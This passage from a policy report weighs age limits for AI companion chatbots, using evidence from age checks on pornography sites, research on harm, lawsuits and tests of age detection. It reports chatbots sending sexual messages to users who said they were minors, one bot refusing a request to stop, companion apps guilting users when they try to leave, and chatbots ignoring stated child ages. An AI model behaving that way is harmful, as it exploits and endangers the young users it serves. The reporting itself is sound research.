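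Google reports relative interest instead of the number of searches, so the 51% fall and the 48% rise may represent very different numbers of people. Its data also can't separate minors from adults. A person who uses a VPN may appear to be searching from another state, which would exaggerate the fall. The Phoenix Center, a think tank, found that the rise in searches for VPNs lasted about 20 weeks, whereas a rise in searches for free pornography showed no sign of fading. But people who already have a VPN don't need to search for one, so VPN use may have lasted longer than the searches.

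Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided most of these problems by using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 American internet users. The records show how long each device spent on each site, and the panel knows where its members live even when they use a VPN. This is what happened to every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites before the restrictions:

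| What happened | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that never restricted access | 50 |
| Stayed on restricted sites, through a VPN | 30 |
| Moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones | 10 |
| No longer spent on adult sites | 10 |

The effect was small mainly because half the time was already going to sites that ignored the law. But even of the 50 hours on sites that did restrict access, people kept 30 by using a VPN and moved 10 elsewhere. They did not shift meaningful time to obscure sites outside the top 25, probably because large sites without checks were still available.

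These figures describe adults, and the panel's software did not record private browsing. Brown and colleagues argue that their separate estimates for 18- to 24-year-olds are a useful guide to teenagers. That may be right, but teenagers could differ in either direction. They have less money for subscriptions and less settled habits, but may have more time and more friends who can help. The study also mostly measured a complete block instead of an age check. Adults in Texas couldn't use Pornhub even if they were willing to show ID, so more of them probably turned to VPNs than would have if the site had offered a check.

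### Age checks on pornography sites in Britain

Britain provides a better test of age checks themselves, because many large pornography sites there now offer a check instead of blocking everyone. Ofcom, a national regulator, has enforced age checks on all pornography sites with British users since July 2025. According to its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), all of the ten most popular sites and most of the top 100 have them.

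Ofcom compared visitor numbers at 58 sites before and after the rules took effect. Numbers fell sharply at sites that introduced checks. Of the 17 sites that never did, 10 gained visitors, including one that grew from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. But traffic at the 17 stayed roughly stable on average, so they can't have absorbed most of the lost visitors. The other visitors may have given up, used a VPN the data didn't capture, or moved to one of the thousands of sites outside the sample. Since January 2026, the number of top 100 sites with checks has fallen steadily as sites without them have become more popular. Ofcom concludes that checks work on individual sites but not yet across the sector.

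Visitor numbers don't separate children from adults, but Ofcom's *Children’s Passive Online Measurement Pornography services* (2026) tracked the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14, with their agreement, between October 2025 and March 2026. In a month, 8% of them visited a pornography site. Half of these children visited only sites with age checks. The other half, about 4% of the panel, visited at least one site without a check and probably saw pornography. Nearly two-thirds of all visits lasted less than ten seconds, which suggests many children reached an age check and left.

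Ofcom changed its methods after an earlier round of tracking, so it can't say whether the 8% represents a fall. Only five children visited pornography sites in both rounds. Their combined visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8 after it introduced checks, but four of the five visited more sites than before. One 14-year-old boy had visited only Pornhub in the first round, for 26 minutes. In the second he visited 25 sites for a total of an hour, including 25 minutes on one site with no check. Five children are too few to show how common this is, and the tracking may have missed some activity because turning on a VPN on an iPhone switched off the tracker.

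BMG Research found that 37% of British children had at some point chosen a website, app or game because it had no age check. Of these children, 52% were looking for games, 38% for chat or messaging apps and 21% for adult content, which in this survey included violent material. About 8% of all children had therefore chosen a service without an age check to see adult content.

VPNs were a less common route. Of the children, 26% had used one, but the most common reason was privacy, and only 7% of all children said they had used one to reach age-restricted websites, apps or games. In answer to a different question, 10% said they had got round an age check by changing their apparent location. Daily users of VPN apps in Britain doubled to about 1.5 million when the rules took effect and had fallen back to 900,000 by November 2025, but nobody knows how many of them were children.

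The British experience also suggests that governments can reduce the number of services that minors can switch to. Ofcom has investigated the providers of 88 adult services, 73% of which have since added age checks or blocked British users. But it estimates that people in Britain visit about 20,000 pornography services, so it has to concentrate on the ones that are growing. Search engines also help children find the rest. Of the tracked children who visited a pornography site, 62% had gone there directly from a search engine at least once.

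### What could replace a companion

People who watch pornography can replace one site with another in seconds. A companion may be harder to replace because it has a particular character and remembers earlier conversations, so some teenagers who lose access might give up, while others might try harder to get back in. The American figure of a 10% fall in use is therefore a poor forecast for companions.

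Minors refused by companion apps probably turn most often to general-purpose chatbots, because most minors already use them, many for personal conversations. An assistant that doesn't play a romantic character may be less likely to foster dependence, and a large company has a reputation to protect. But the two kinds of product have much in common, and it is unclear whether an hour of emotional conversation with a general-purpose chatbot is safer than an hour with a companion.

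Lesser-known companion apps are a more worrying alternative. If Character.AI turns a teenager away, they could try a service that still asks only for a birth date. Small companies may spend less on safety and be harder for regulators to reach. The British and Irish Law Education Technology Association warned in evidence to Ofcom that people who leave regulated pornography sites may end up on sites with pirated or illegal content. Something similar could happen with companions, but it is unclear how much worse the lesser-known apps are.

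A user can also download a language model and run it on their own computer or phone. No company handles the conversation, so nobody can check the user's age, add a safeguard later or notice that a child is talking about suicide. But the conversations also stay private, and no company makes money by prolonging them. Running a model this way takes more effort than opening an app and often needs a powerful device, so it is likely to attract few minors, though they could include some of the most determined users.

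Some teenagers would turn to people instead, as supporters of a ban hope, but not all the time they spend away from chatbots would be spent with friends. A friend, parent or counsellor may well be better than a chatbot, if the teenager has one to talk to. Strangers online may be worse. Among children in the BMG Research survey who had got round an age check and had been contacted by an adult they didn't know in the previous three months, 29% said this contact had happened only after they got round a check.

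### How switching changes the total effect

Suppose that 100 minors use a companion and each suffers one unit of harm. A new age limit makes 40 of them leave. Of those 40, 15 move to a service that is twice as harmful and 25 stop using such services altogether, with no further harm. The total is then

(60 × 1) + (15 × 2) + (25 × 0) = 90

so harm falls by 10%, although 40% of users have left. If 20 of the 40 had switched, the total would have been 60 + 40 = 100, and the law would have achieved nothing. In general,

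reduction in harm = share who leave × (1 − share of leavers who switch × relative harm of the alternative)

and in this example 0.40 × (1 − 0.375 × 2) = 0.10. The result depends heavily on the relative harm of the alternative:

| Harm of the alternative, compared with the original | Change in total harm if 15 of the 40 switch | Switchers needed to cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Half as harmful | −32.5% | More than the 40 who left |
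| Equally harmful | −25% | 40 |
| Twice as harmful | −10% | 20 |
| Three times as harmful | +5% | 13 or 14 |

In the American pornography data, restricted sites lost 20 of their 50 hours, of which 10 moved to unrestricted sites and 10 disappeared. If an hour on an unrestricted site were twice as harmful as an hour on a restricted one, the laws would have had no net benefit. After the flavour bans, daily vaping fell by 3.6 percentage points and daily smoking rose by 2.2, so the bans did more harm than good in that age group if daily smoking is more than 1.6 times as harmful as daily vaping.

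Some alternatives to an AI companion are probably less harmful than the original, and others more harmful. If 12 of the 15 switchers went to a general-purpose chatbot that was half as harmful and 3 went to an obscure app that was three times as harmful, total harm would be 60 + 6 + 9 = 75, a reduction of 25%. If the split were reversed, total harm would be 97.5, a reduction of only 2.5%, even though the same number of people would leave and the same number would switch. A limit that also made general-purpose chatbots unavailable could therefore backfire if it pushed more users towards the obscure apps.

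These examples also assume that everyone suffers the same harm to begin with, when the users who are worst affected may be the most determined to continue. Suppose that the 15 who switch had been suffering 2 units of harm each and the 25 who stop only 0.4 each, so that the 40 leavers still account for 40 units. If the new service doubles the switchers' harm, the total becomes

(60 × 1) + (15 × 4) + (25 × 0) = 120

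and harm rises by 20%, even though fewer minors use any companion at all. An evaluation that followed only the average user would miss this, so it would need to include enough heavy users and find out where they went.

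## What harm do AI companions do to minors, and would less access reduce it?

AI companions have sent sexual messages to users who said they were minors, and lawsuits allege that chatbots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Some young users also say they became so dependent on companions that they lost sleep, neglected schoolwork and lost friends. Nobody knows how common these harms are. No study has yet shown that minors are better off when they use companions less, and reducing access would take away something that helps some of them.

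Whether a companion harms someone depends on what the alternative is. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) compare the user's life with what it would be without the companion and with a more responsibly designed one. Limiting access moves a minor towards having no companion, while limiting features moves them towards having a better one. Suppose a companion comforts a lonely 15-year-old but makes her feel guilty whenever she logs off. If she is better off with it than with no companion, but would be better off still with one that lets her leave, an access limit would hurt her and a feature limit would help her.

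### Sexual content and encouragement of self-harm

The evidence on harmful messages is the most direct, because a transcript shows what the chatbot wrote. For sexual content, the evidence comes mostly from company documents and users' accounts. Knox and colleagues cite reports that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and that xAI put a sexually explicit companion in its Grok app while the iPhone version was rated for ages 12 and over.

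Users' accounts suggest some of this content reaches people who don't want it. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied Reddit posts that teenagers had probably written. One user told a flirting bot they were underage, and it kept using sexual language. Another set up a character as a parent, but the bot kept turning the relationship sexual. A third told a bot to stop, and it replied that it would continue.

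Such posts can't show how often this happens or how it affects teenagers in the long run. But few people would demand proof of lasting damage before objecting to sexual conversations with a child, so preventing them takes less evidence to justify than limits based on concerns about loneliness or dependence.

For self-harm, the best evidence comes from testers who pose as teenagers. They put prompts to ChatGPT in July and early August 2026, then repeated them after 18 August, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which restricts accounts that the company knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports the results from more than 4,000 prompts. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play. After the launch, however, it failed to refer users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have, and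 it still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person.

The testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, adds that some of these conversations lasted an hour. Fowler works with the institute and describes the same tests, so his article is not independent confirmation. The institute concluded that nobody under 18 should use ChatGPT until OpenAI can offer a safe version.

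These tests have some of the same weaknesses as test purchases in shops. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics, so tests on new accounts are a good guide to what happens to a teenager who has just signed up, but not to a long-standing user. The testers also chose what to type, so the tests show that the safeguards often fail when a teenager needs them, but not how many teenagers need them or are harmed when they fail.

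Failures can also be hard to reproduce. Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI alleges that in 2025 the company's bots encouraged users, some of them children, to starve and injure themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to get similar replies but couldn't. The company had added safeguards by then and may have fixed the problem. But a journalist's brief test could easily miss a failure that occurs only with certain characters or after weeks of conversation.

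### Where the lawsuits stand

According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records on an app maker's website, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026. The best-known case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, including the claim that the app was a defective product, without deciding whether the claims were true.

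The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and Garcia permanently dropped the case on 15 October. Three other families ended their suits against Character.AI that month. Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company had meanwhile filed for bankruptcy protection and begun looking for a buyer.

The cases against OpenAI are at an earlier stage. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated suits in San Francisco, not all of them about minors. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents several plaintiffs, filed one of the suits over the death of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had led the boy to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their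 Fight*).

Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. These eight suits should count as one set of allegations, because the states share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). All the alleged incidents may predate ChatGPT for Teens, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

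Many of these cases involve general-purpose chatbots. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that a North Carolina couple allege Google's Gemini drew their 13-year-old daughter into a "life-threatening obsession" on a laptop from her school. A law that covered only products marketed as companions would not have kept her from using Gemini.

Even a complete transcript can't show whether a teenager would have lived without the chatbot. Young people in despair look for someone to talk to, so some who would have died anyway will have talked to a chatbot in their last weeks. Chatbots may also have helped others stay alive, and their families have no reason to sue. The lawsuits are good evidence that chatbots can respond terribly to a child in crisis, but they can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of deaths.

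### Dependence and time with friends

Dependence is harder to judge than a harmful message, because regular use is not in itself harmful. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) classes growing dependence as a risk of harm and reserves "realized harm" for damage that has already happened. A teenager who talks to a companion every evening may be at risk, but the harm would be any loss of sleep or friendship that followed.

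Surveys often find that people who turn to chatbots for emotional support are less happy than others. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study of young adults in which those who used AI for emotional support had more depression and anxiety, while those who used it for learning had less of both and were less lonely. Like Gallup's poll on loneliness, the study can't show whether people's use of AI affected their mental health or their mental health affected how they used AI.

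Studies that question the same people more than once can help show whether poor mental health comes before AI use or after it. The same review describes one such study of Chinese adolescents, in which those who were anxious or depressed at the start were more likely to depend on AI later, but dependence on AI did not predict worse mental health afterwards. If this holds for companions, much of the link in surveys comes from troubled teenagers turning to AI, and taking the AI away would do little for them. But the study concerned dependence on AI in general, and teenagers who rely on it for homework may differ greatly from those who rely on it for affection.

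*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice and found that those who kept using companions tended to have lower well-being later, partly because they had less contact with other people. This supports the fear that companions displace friends. But a quarrel with friends could also lead a teenager to see less of them, talk to her companion more and feel worse. Two surveys can't fully separate the effects of a quarrel like this from those of the companion.

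Displacement is also hard to measure. *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, a study of people aged roughly 18 to 29, relied on users to judge how much chatbots had displaced their offline social life. Few people can say reliably how often they would have seen their friends without a chatbot. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the wider literature, concludes that researchers have documented dependence and displacement in some groups but have not measured how much of either results from companion use across the population.

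A randomised trial avoids the problem that people who choose to use a companion may already differ from those who don't. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, which is evidence against companions being inherently addictive. But people assigned to chat with a companion may form weaker attachments than teenagers who seek one out, and three weeks is a short time for a relationship.

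The result may also depend on the app. The same paper describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation, such as making users feel guilty, when they tried to say goodbye. These tactics significantly increased engagement. We could conclude little about apps that use them from a trial of a companion that doesn't.

Parents and experts look for different signs of trouble. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, collected 253 Character.AI conversations from 11 users aged 13 to 21 and showed excerpts to parents and developmental psychology experts in 26 interviews. Parents tended to treat a single mention of suicide or a single flirtatious line as high risk. Experts looked for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm or sustained dependence. If the experts are right, a safeguard that checks each message separately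 may miss dependence.

### Loss of privacy

A teenager who confides in a companion gives a company a private record. The loss of privacy is immediate, but little evidence shows how often it leads to further harm, such as a leak or blackmail. According to Fortune, Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, one user found that old conversations had disappeared, and another worried that the company kept data even with history turned off.

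Less use would reduce this harm almost automatically, because fewer conversations would be recorded. The reduction would be smaller if teenagers confided in another chatbot instead. Age checks can also collect sensitive data. One user in the study stopped using a service when it asked to verify their face, because they feared hackers or being identified.

### What young users wrote about relying on companions

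A September 2026 study by Namvarpour and colleagues gives the fullest picture of how young people describe these relationships. The researchers searched 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities for keywords that might indicate overreliance. They then used a language model to estimate whether each post's author was aged 13 to 17, based on clues such as a stated age or a mention of school. In a check of 1,000 posts, 95% of those labelled as teenage were labelled correctly, and the model identified 74% of the teenage posts, though nobody verified any author's age.

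The final collection contained 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts by 3,523 authors. Software grouped similar quotations, and two researchers reviewed the groups, kept 53 topics and arranged them into seven themes. A post could belong to more than one theme.

| Theme | Posts |
|---|---|
| Guilt, stigma, trouble at school and excessive use | 1,730 |
| AI as a source of emotional support that is always available | 1,553 |
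| Emotional dependence and its effects on relationships and well-being | 844 |
| Unwanted romantic, sexual or stereotyped behaviour by bots | 801 |
| Effects of role play on identity, memory and feelings | 664 |
| Updates, subscriptions, filters, data practices and technical failures | 584 |
| Why adolescents are vulnerable, and how they react to restrictions | 401 |

The most common theme appears in 44% of the posts, but that doesn't mean 44% of young users have such problems. The researchers searched for words about attachment and distress, and favored passages about dependence when choosing quotations. People who aren't troubled by their habits also have little reason to post about them. The counts describe what worried users write about, and the researchers don't claim to show how common the experiences are.

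Some of these users described serious harms. One user was giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another kept using the chatbot instead of preparing for exams. A third did well in hard classes but didn't enjoy them, because they were thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke. Role play changed how some users saw themselves, and one sometimes couldn't remember whether an event had happened in a chat or in real life.

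Users could become attached even though they knew the companion was artificial. One felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. Namvarpour and colleagues think such feelings arise because the companion answers at once, remembers earlier conversations and seems to have a personality. A label saying that the companion is a machine would probably not prevent attachment, because these users already knew that.

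Users had mixed views on age restrictions. Some wanted sensible limits for younger people and no sexual material, but objected to losing access altogether. One wrote that many teenagers use the apps mainly for comfort, creativity and getting through hard moments. Another had used a companion to manage their mental health and lost access because they were a minor. Users also stressed that people need alternatives and time to adjust. Namvarpour and colleagues conclude that a person can support stronger protection for minors and still regard sudden, total removal as harmful.

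Distress after losing an AI companion doesn't prove that the companion was helping, since smokers also feel terrible when they give up cigarettes. One user had a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable, which could be a sign of valuable support or of a dependence that was already harmful. Teenagers who felt relieved to lose access may also have been less likely to post about it.

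Still, the distress is real, and it could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. Eom and colleagues describe similar grief among adult users of the companion app Replika when it removed erotic role play in 2023. The 20 users they interviewed rejected both prohibition and deregulation. The loss falls mainly on people who already have a companion, so a limit introduced with notice and human support could avoid some of it.

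### Evidence that companions help

Robb and Mann's survey suggests that some teenagers carry social skills over from companions to real life, and the Reddit posts give examples. One user rehearsed romantic conversations with a bot and then found the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Another tried out different pronouns in a chat and realised that their assigned gender didn't fit. Others used fictional scenes to approach painful experiences they couldn't discuss directly. The parents and experts whom Yu and colleagues interviewed also saw some value in this kind of rehearsal, as long as the conversations were suitable for the user's age.

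Companions are also available when people are not. A teenager may need a parent's permission to see a counsellor and may have to wait weeks for an appointment, but can talk to a companion at 2 a.m. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a study of students who used chatbots based on GPT-3, an early language model. About 90% of them were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations. The paper suggests that companions may be a lifeline for students in acute distress. The loneliness figures show that lonely students use companions, but not whether companions help them.

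Better evidence of benefit comes from chatbots that deliver a structured treatment, such as exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* reports promising but inconsistent reductions in symptoms, often from small studies. These results are a reason to exempt therapeutic tools from an age limit, but they don't show that companions are therapeutic, because a companion that role-plays as a boyfriend or a vampire does something quite different.

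Most of the evidence that companions help users has the same defects as the evidence that they cause dependence. Both rely on users' own reports, come largely from adults and rarely include a good comparison group. A sceptic who dismisses the surveys linking companions to loneliness on these grounds can't consistently rely on the surveys in which users say that companions help.

The people who benefit most from AI companions may also be the most at risk of harm. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was most strongly linked to higher well-being among lonely people. It also cites research that associated intensive use with lower well-being, particularly among people who disclosed a lot to the chatbot and had little support from others. An age limit would most affect children with mental health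 conditions, who use companions more than other children do. Nobody yet knows whether it would leave them better or worse off on average.

### How the harm differs from that of tobacco and alcohol

| | Tobacco | Alcohol | AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the product cause the harm? | Yes, beyond reasonable doubt | Yes, beyond reasonable doubt | Yes for exposure to harmful messages; uncertain for mental health and friendships |
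| Who suffers? | Most long-term smokers face a higher risk, which grows with use | Risk grows with drinking, especially on heavy occasions | Possibly a small group of vulnerable or heavy users |
| When? | Mostly decades later | Crashes within hours, disease after years | Harmful messages at once, dependence over weeks or months |
| Can the maker remove the harmful part? | Not from a cigarette | No, since alcohol itself does the damage | Sometimes |

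The benefit of limiting access to AI companions is harder to predict because it is uncertain whether using them causes harm. An age limit that stops a teenager from ever smoking almost certainly improves her prospects, so a regulator can count a fall in smoking as a success without waiting for cancer rates to fall. A fall in companion use would not be enough to show success, because teenagers might sleep more and spend more time with friends, or they might be just as lonely and have one fewer way to cope.

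How harm is distributed among minors matters just as much. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 minors use companions. Fifty are vulnerable and suffer 10 units of harm each, while the other 950 suffer none. If an access limit led 40% of the 950 to stop but only 10% of the vulnerable users, because they are more attached, the number of users would fall by 38.5% and total harm by only 10%.

- Fall in use: (380 + 5) ÷ 1,000 = 38.5%
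- Fall in harm: (5 × 10) ÷ (50 × 10) = 10%

If all 1,000 users had suffered equally, harm would have fallen by 38.5% too. A safeguard that halved the harm to the 50 vulnerable users would reduce the total by 50% without making anyone leave. The available evidence suggests that harm is somewhat concentrated among vulnerable users, since loneliness and weak social support seem to increase the risk of dependence, but there is too little of it to estimate how much. Harm from sexual content may be less concentrated, because bots have sent it to users who were only playing a game.

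A higher drinking age can prevent a crash on the night it takes effect, whereas a higher tobacco age mostly prevents disease decades later by keeping people from becoming addicted. An age limit on AI companions would have both immediate and delayed benefits. Exposure to harmful messages would fall as soon as minors lost access, but much of the reduction in dependence would come later, as younger children grew up without becoming attached to a companion. Current users would feel the loss immediately, so an evaluation in the first few months could capture most of the limit's harms and miss many of its benefits.

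The greatest difference from tobacco is that a chatbot company can remove a harmful feature and keep the rest of its product. OpenAI made ChatGPT refuse explicit sexual role play, for example, whereas a tobacco company can't sell a cigarette without smoke. Where such a change works, barring minors altogether adds little protection against that particular harm and takes away the benefits. Companies could also remove messages that urge users to stay when they say goodbye, since a companion can give support without them.

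Dependence is harder to remove because the features that cause it, such as constant availability, memory and patience, are also the ones users value. Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence in users under 18, but the Youth AI Safety Institute found that it still talked like a friend. If emotional dependence turns out to do serious harm, the case for an access limit becomes much stronger, because companies may be unable to prevent dependence without removing most of what makes the product a companion.

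### What would show that less use means less harm

A randomised trial with teenagers who already use companions would be the best test. With their consent and their parents', researchers could assign them to three groups for several months. One group would continue as before, one would stop, and one would use a version without romance, guilt-inducing farewells or other suspect features. Comparing the first group with the second would show the effect of losing access, and comparing it with the third would show the effect of a better design. These comparisons match the two alternatives that Knox and colleagues describe.

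The trial would have to be much larger than the one with 183 people. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

16 ÷ (difference in standard deviations)²

The earlier trial had about 91 people in each of its two groups, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is large for a change in well-being. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would take 1,600 people in each of three groups, or 4,800 in all. Researchers would also need to deliberately recruit many heavy and lonely users.

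Researchers should measure sleep, schoolwork, loneliness, depression and time with friends, and use phone records to check which chatbots participants used and what they switched to. They would also need to give participants access to professional help and have a plan for anyone who got worse after losing a companion.

Suicide is too rare for a trial of this size to detect an effect on it. Researchers would instead have to use death and hospital records to compare places that adopt limits at different times, or people just under and just over 18. These comparisons would have the same weaknesses as those in the alcohol research.

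There would be good reason to expect an access limit to reduce harm if the teenagers who stopped using companions were sleeping more, seeing more of their friends and no more depressed several months later, and if this was also true of those who had been lonely. If teenagers with the redesigned companion did just as well, feature limits would be the better choice, because they would achieve the same gain with less restriction. If lonely teenagers got worse without a companion and stayed worse, cutting off access would harm some of the people it was meant to protect.

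## How well can an online service tell who is a minor?

The best software for estimating age from a face now stops nearly all 14-year-olds, but it also sends most 18- to 20-year-olds to a second check, usually of an ID document. Predicting a user's age from their conversations and habits is less trouble for them, but chatbot companies have published almost nothing about how often it fails. Online checks can also leave a record, unlike a shop assistant's glance at an ID card.

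### The main methods

The comparison below draws mainly on Liu and Scheffler's review of American laws and methods and on *Child safety vs privacy*, a Transformer article about age checks for chatbots.

| Method | What the user does | What the service or its contractor learns | How it usually fails | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Types a birth date or ticks a box | Whatever the user claims | Minors lie | Almost none |
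| Prediction from behaviour | Nothing extra | A likely age, based on conversations and habits | Some teenagers behave like adults, and some adults like teenagers | Building and testing the model |
| Facial age estimation | Takes a selfie or short video | A face image, unless the phone analyses it | Estimates are often years out, and an older friend can take the selfie | A second check for people near the limit |
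| Bank or card record | Links an account | That the user has an adult's account | Minors borrow a card, and some adults have none | Excluding adults without an account |
| ID upload | Photographs a document, sometimes with a selfie | Name, address and ID number as well as birth date | Minors use forged or borrowed documents, and some adults have none | Staff to review doubtful documents, and customers who give up |
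| Digital credential | Approves a request in a phone app | As little as "over 18" | Minors borrow an unlocked phone, and some adults lack a suitable one | Connecting to many apps and ID issuers |

Companies often combine these methods, for example by predicting everyone's age and asking for a selfie or ID only in doubtful cases. Ma and colleagues found that researchers use "age verification" for anything from checking a document to accepting an unchecked birth date, so the label can mislead. Most of the American state laws on pornography sites are also vague, requiring "reasonable" methods without setting a limit on errors.

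### Why companies went on believing birth dates

Self-declaration lasted so long in the United States partly because companies had a legal reason not to find out more. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires services aimed at children to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. Other services need consent only if they have "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13. According to Transformer, the usual interpretation is that a company may accept the answer of anyone who ticks an age box.

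A company that checked ages more carefully would discover children, and would then have to contact their parents or remove them. If it accepted whatever age users typed, it could keep them as users without contacting their parents. Tobacco shops can't use ignorance as an excuse in this way, because the Food and Drug Administration can penalise a shop without proving that the clerk knew the buyer was under age.

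COPPA's actual knowledge standard is less lenient than it sounds, as Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces COPPA, says in its guidance that a service may have actual knowledge if a child reveals her age, for instance by mentioning her school year in a post. Some states also count wilful disregard of a user's age as knowledge. This matters more for chatbots than for most services, because users tell them so much about their lives. But COPPA protects only the data of children under 13, so even perfect compliance would not keep a 15-year-old away from a romantic companion.

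### Can a chatbot tell a child from an adult?

Figueira and colleagues tested whether popular chatbots recognise children and, if so, act on it. In December 2025 and January 2026, they ran 1,050 automated conversations with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. All five companies bar children under 13, although Google allows them on accounts a parent supervises.

The researchers wrote messages in the style of children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, with spelling mistakes to match. Some messages stated an age, a birthday or a school year. Others only hinted at the user's age, through simple sums or a question about a Mario game. After each message, they asked the chatbot to estimate the user's age. They ended every conversation by asking for a short poem about dogs, to see whether the chatbot would still respond.

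When the supposed child stated an age, the chatbots put it under 13 in 93% of short conversations and 99% of longer ones. Hints were much less informative, especially for older children:

| Supposed age | Judged under 13 after one hint | Judged under 13 after six hints |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 67% |
| 7 | 16% | 47% |
| 9 | 6% | 47% |
| 11 | 3% | 7% |
| All four ages | 19% | 42% |

No chatbot blocked a user in any of the 720 conversations with supposed children. In two conversations, the chatbot suggested having a trusted adult nearby or one to talk to, but didn't mention parental consent.

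Figueira and colleagues suspect "willful ignorance", because the chatbots estimated the ages of teenagers and adults more readily than those of children. Meta AI often answered supposed 5-year-olds with emojis and slang, yet estimated that they were over 20 until they stated their age. Some of this could have a more innocent explanation, since most chatbot users are adults, which makes "adult" a sensible guess when there is little evidence, and chatbots tend to copy a user's style. But neither point explains why the chatbots carried on as normal after a user had written "i am 9 years old".

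Technical difficulty doesn't explain it either. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 model written instructions to keep track of the user's likely age and to end the chat once it was confident that the user was under 13. It ended 59 of the 60 short conversations in which a supposed child stated an age. It rarely ended a chat on weak evidence. After a single hint, it ended only 6 of 72 conversations, all with supposed 5-year-olds. It also ended all 12 of the longer conversations after at most a few hints.

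The researchers never logged in during these tests, so they could not have detected a system that monitors an account over several weeks. They also focused on children under 13, whereas a limit on companions would mostly concern teenagers. The chatbots put supposed teenagers in the 13 to 17 age range after one hint in 78% of cases, but those hints included questions about school sports teams and exams that only high school pupils take. A 16-year-old who wants to talk about a bad day may reveal much less, and nobody tested whether the chatbots could tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old student.

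### Age prediction by chatbot companies

OpenAI runs a separate system that predicts whether each account belongs to someone under 18. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists some of the signals it uses, including the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active and the user's stated age. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of conversation. When the prediction is uncertain, OpenAI applies the restrictions for teenagers. An adult misclassified as a minor can appeal with a selfie or an ID document. Biometric Update, a trade news site, likens the system to one that YouTube uses. Character.AI has announced that it also estimates ages internally.

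OpenAI's announcement gives no error rate, but Sherwood News repeats a Wall Street Journal report from March 2026 that ChatGPT's age-detection system classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder puts the number of users under 18 at about 100 million a week, so at that rate ChatGPT would treat roughly 12 million minors as adults. There is no comparable figure for adults classed as minors. Some adults have complained of this error, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*, but complaints can't show how common it is.

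The error rate could also be much higher than 12% among minors who lie about their age. If 80 of every 100 minors give their true age when they sign up and the system classifies all of them correctly, then the 12 it misses must all be among the 20 who lied, an error rate of 60%. An age limit has to work on this group, because the service can identify the others from the birth dates they give.

In 2026, testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute registered ChatGPT accounts as adults and used them over many days. None of the accounts switched to the version for teenagers, even when a tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged this in the conversation. Real teenagers might be easier to detect, because testers may not behave like them in other ways, such as when they log in. Still, a system that is supposed to choose the safer option when unsure should have reacted to a user who said they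 were 13.

### What error rates mean for a million users

Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors. Its system identifies 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults as minors.

- Minors missed: 10% × 100,000 = 10,000
- Adults flagged: 5% × 900,000 = 45,000
- Adults as a share of everyone flagged: 45,000 ÷ (90,000 + 45,000) = one third

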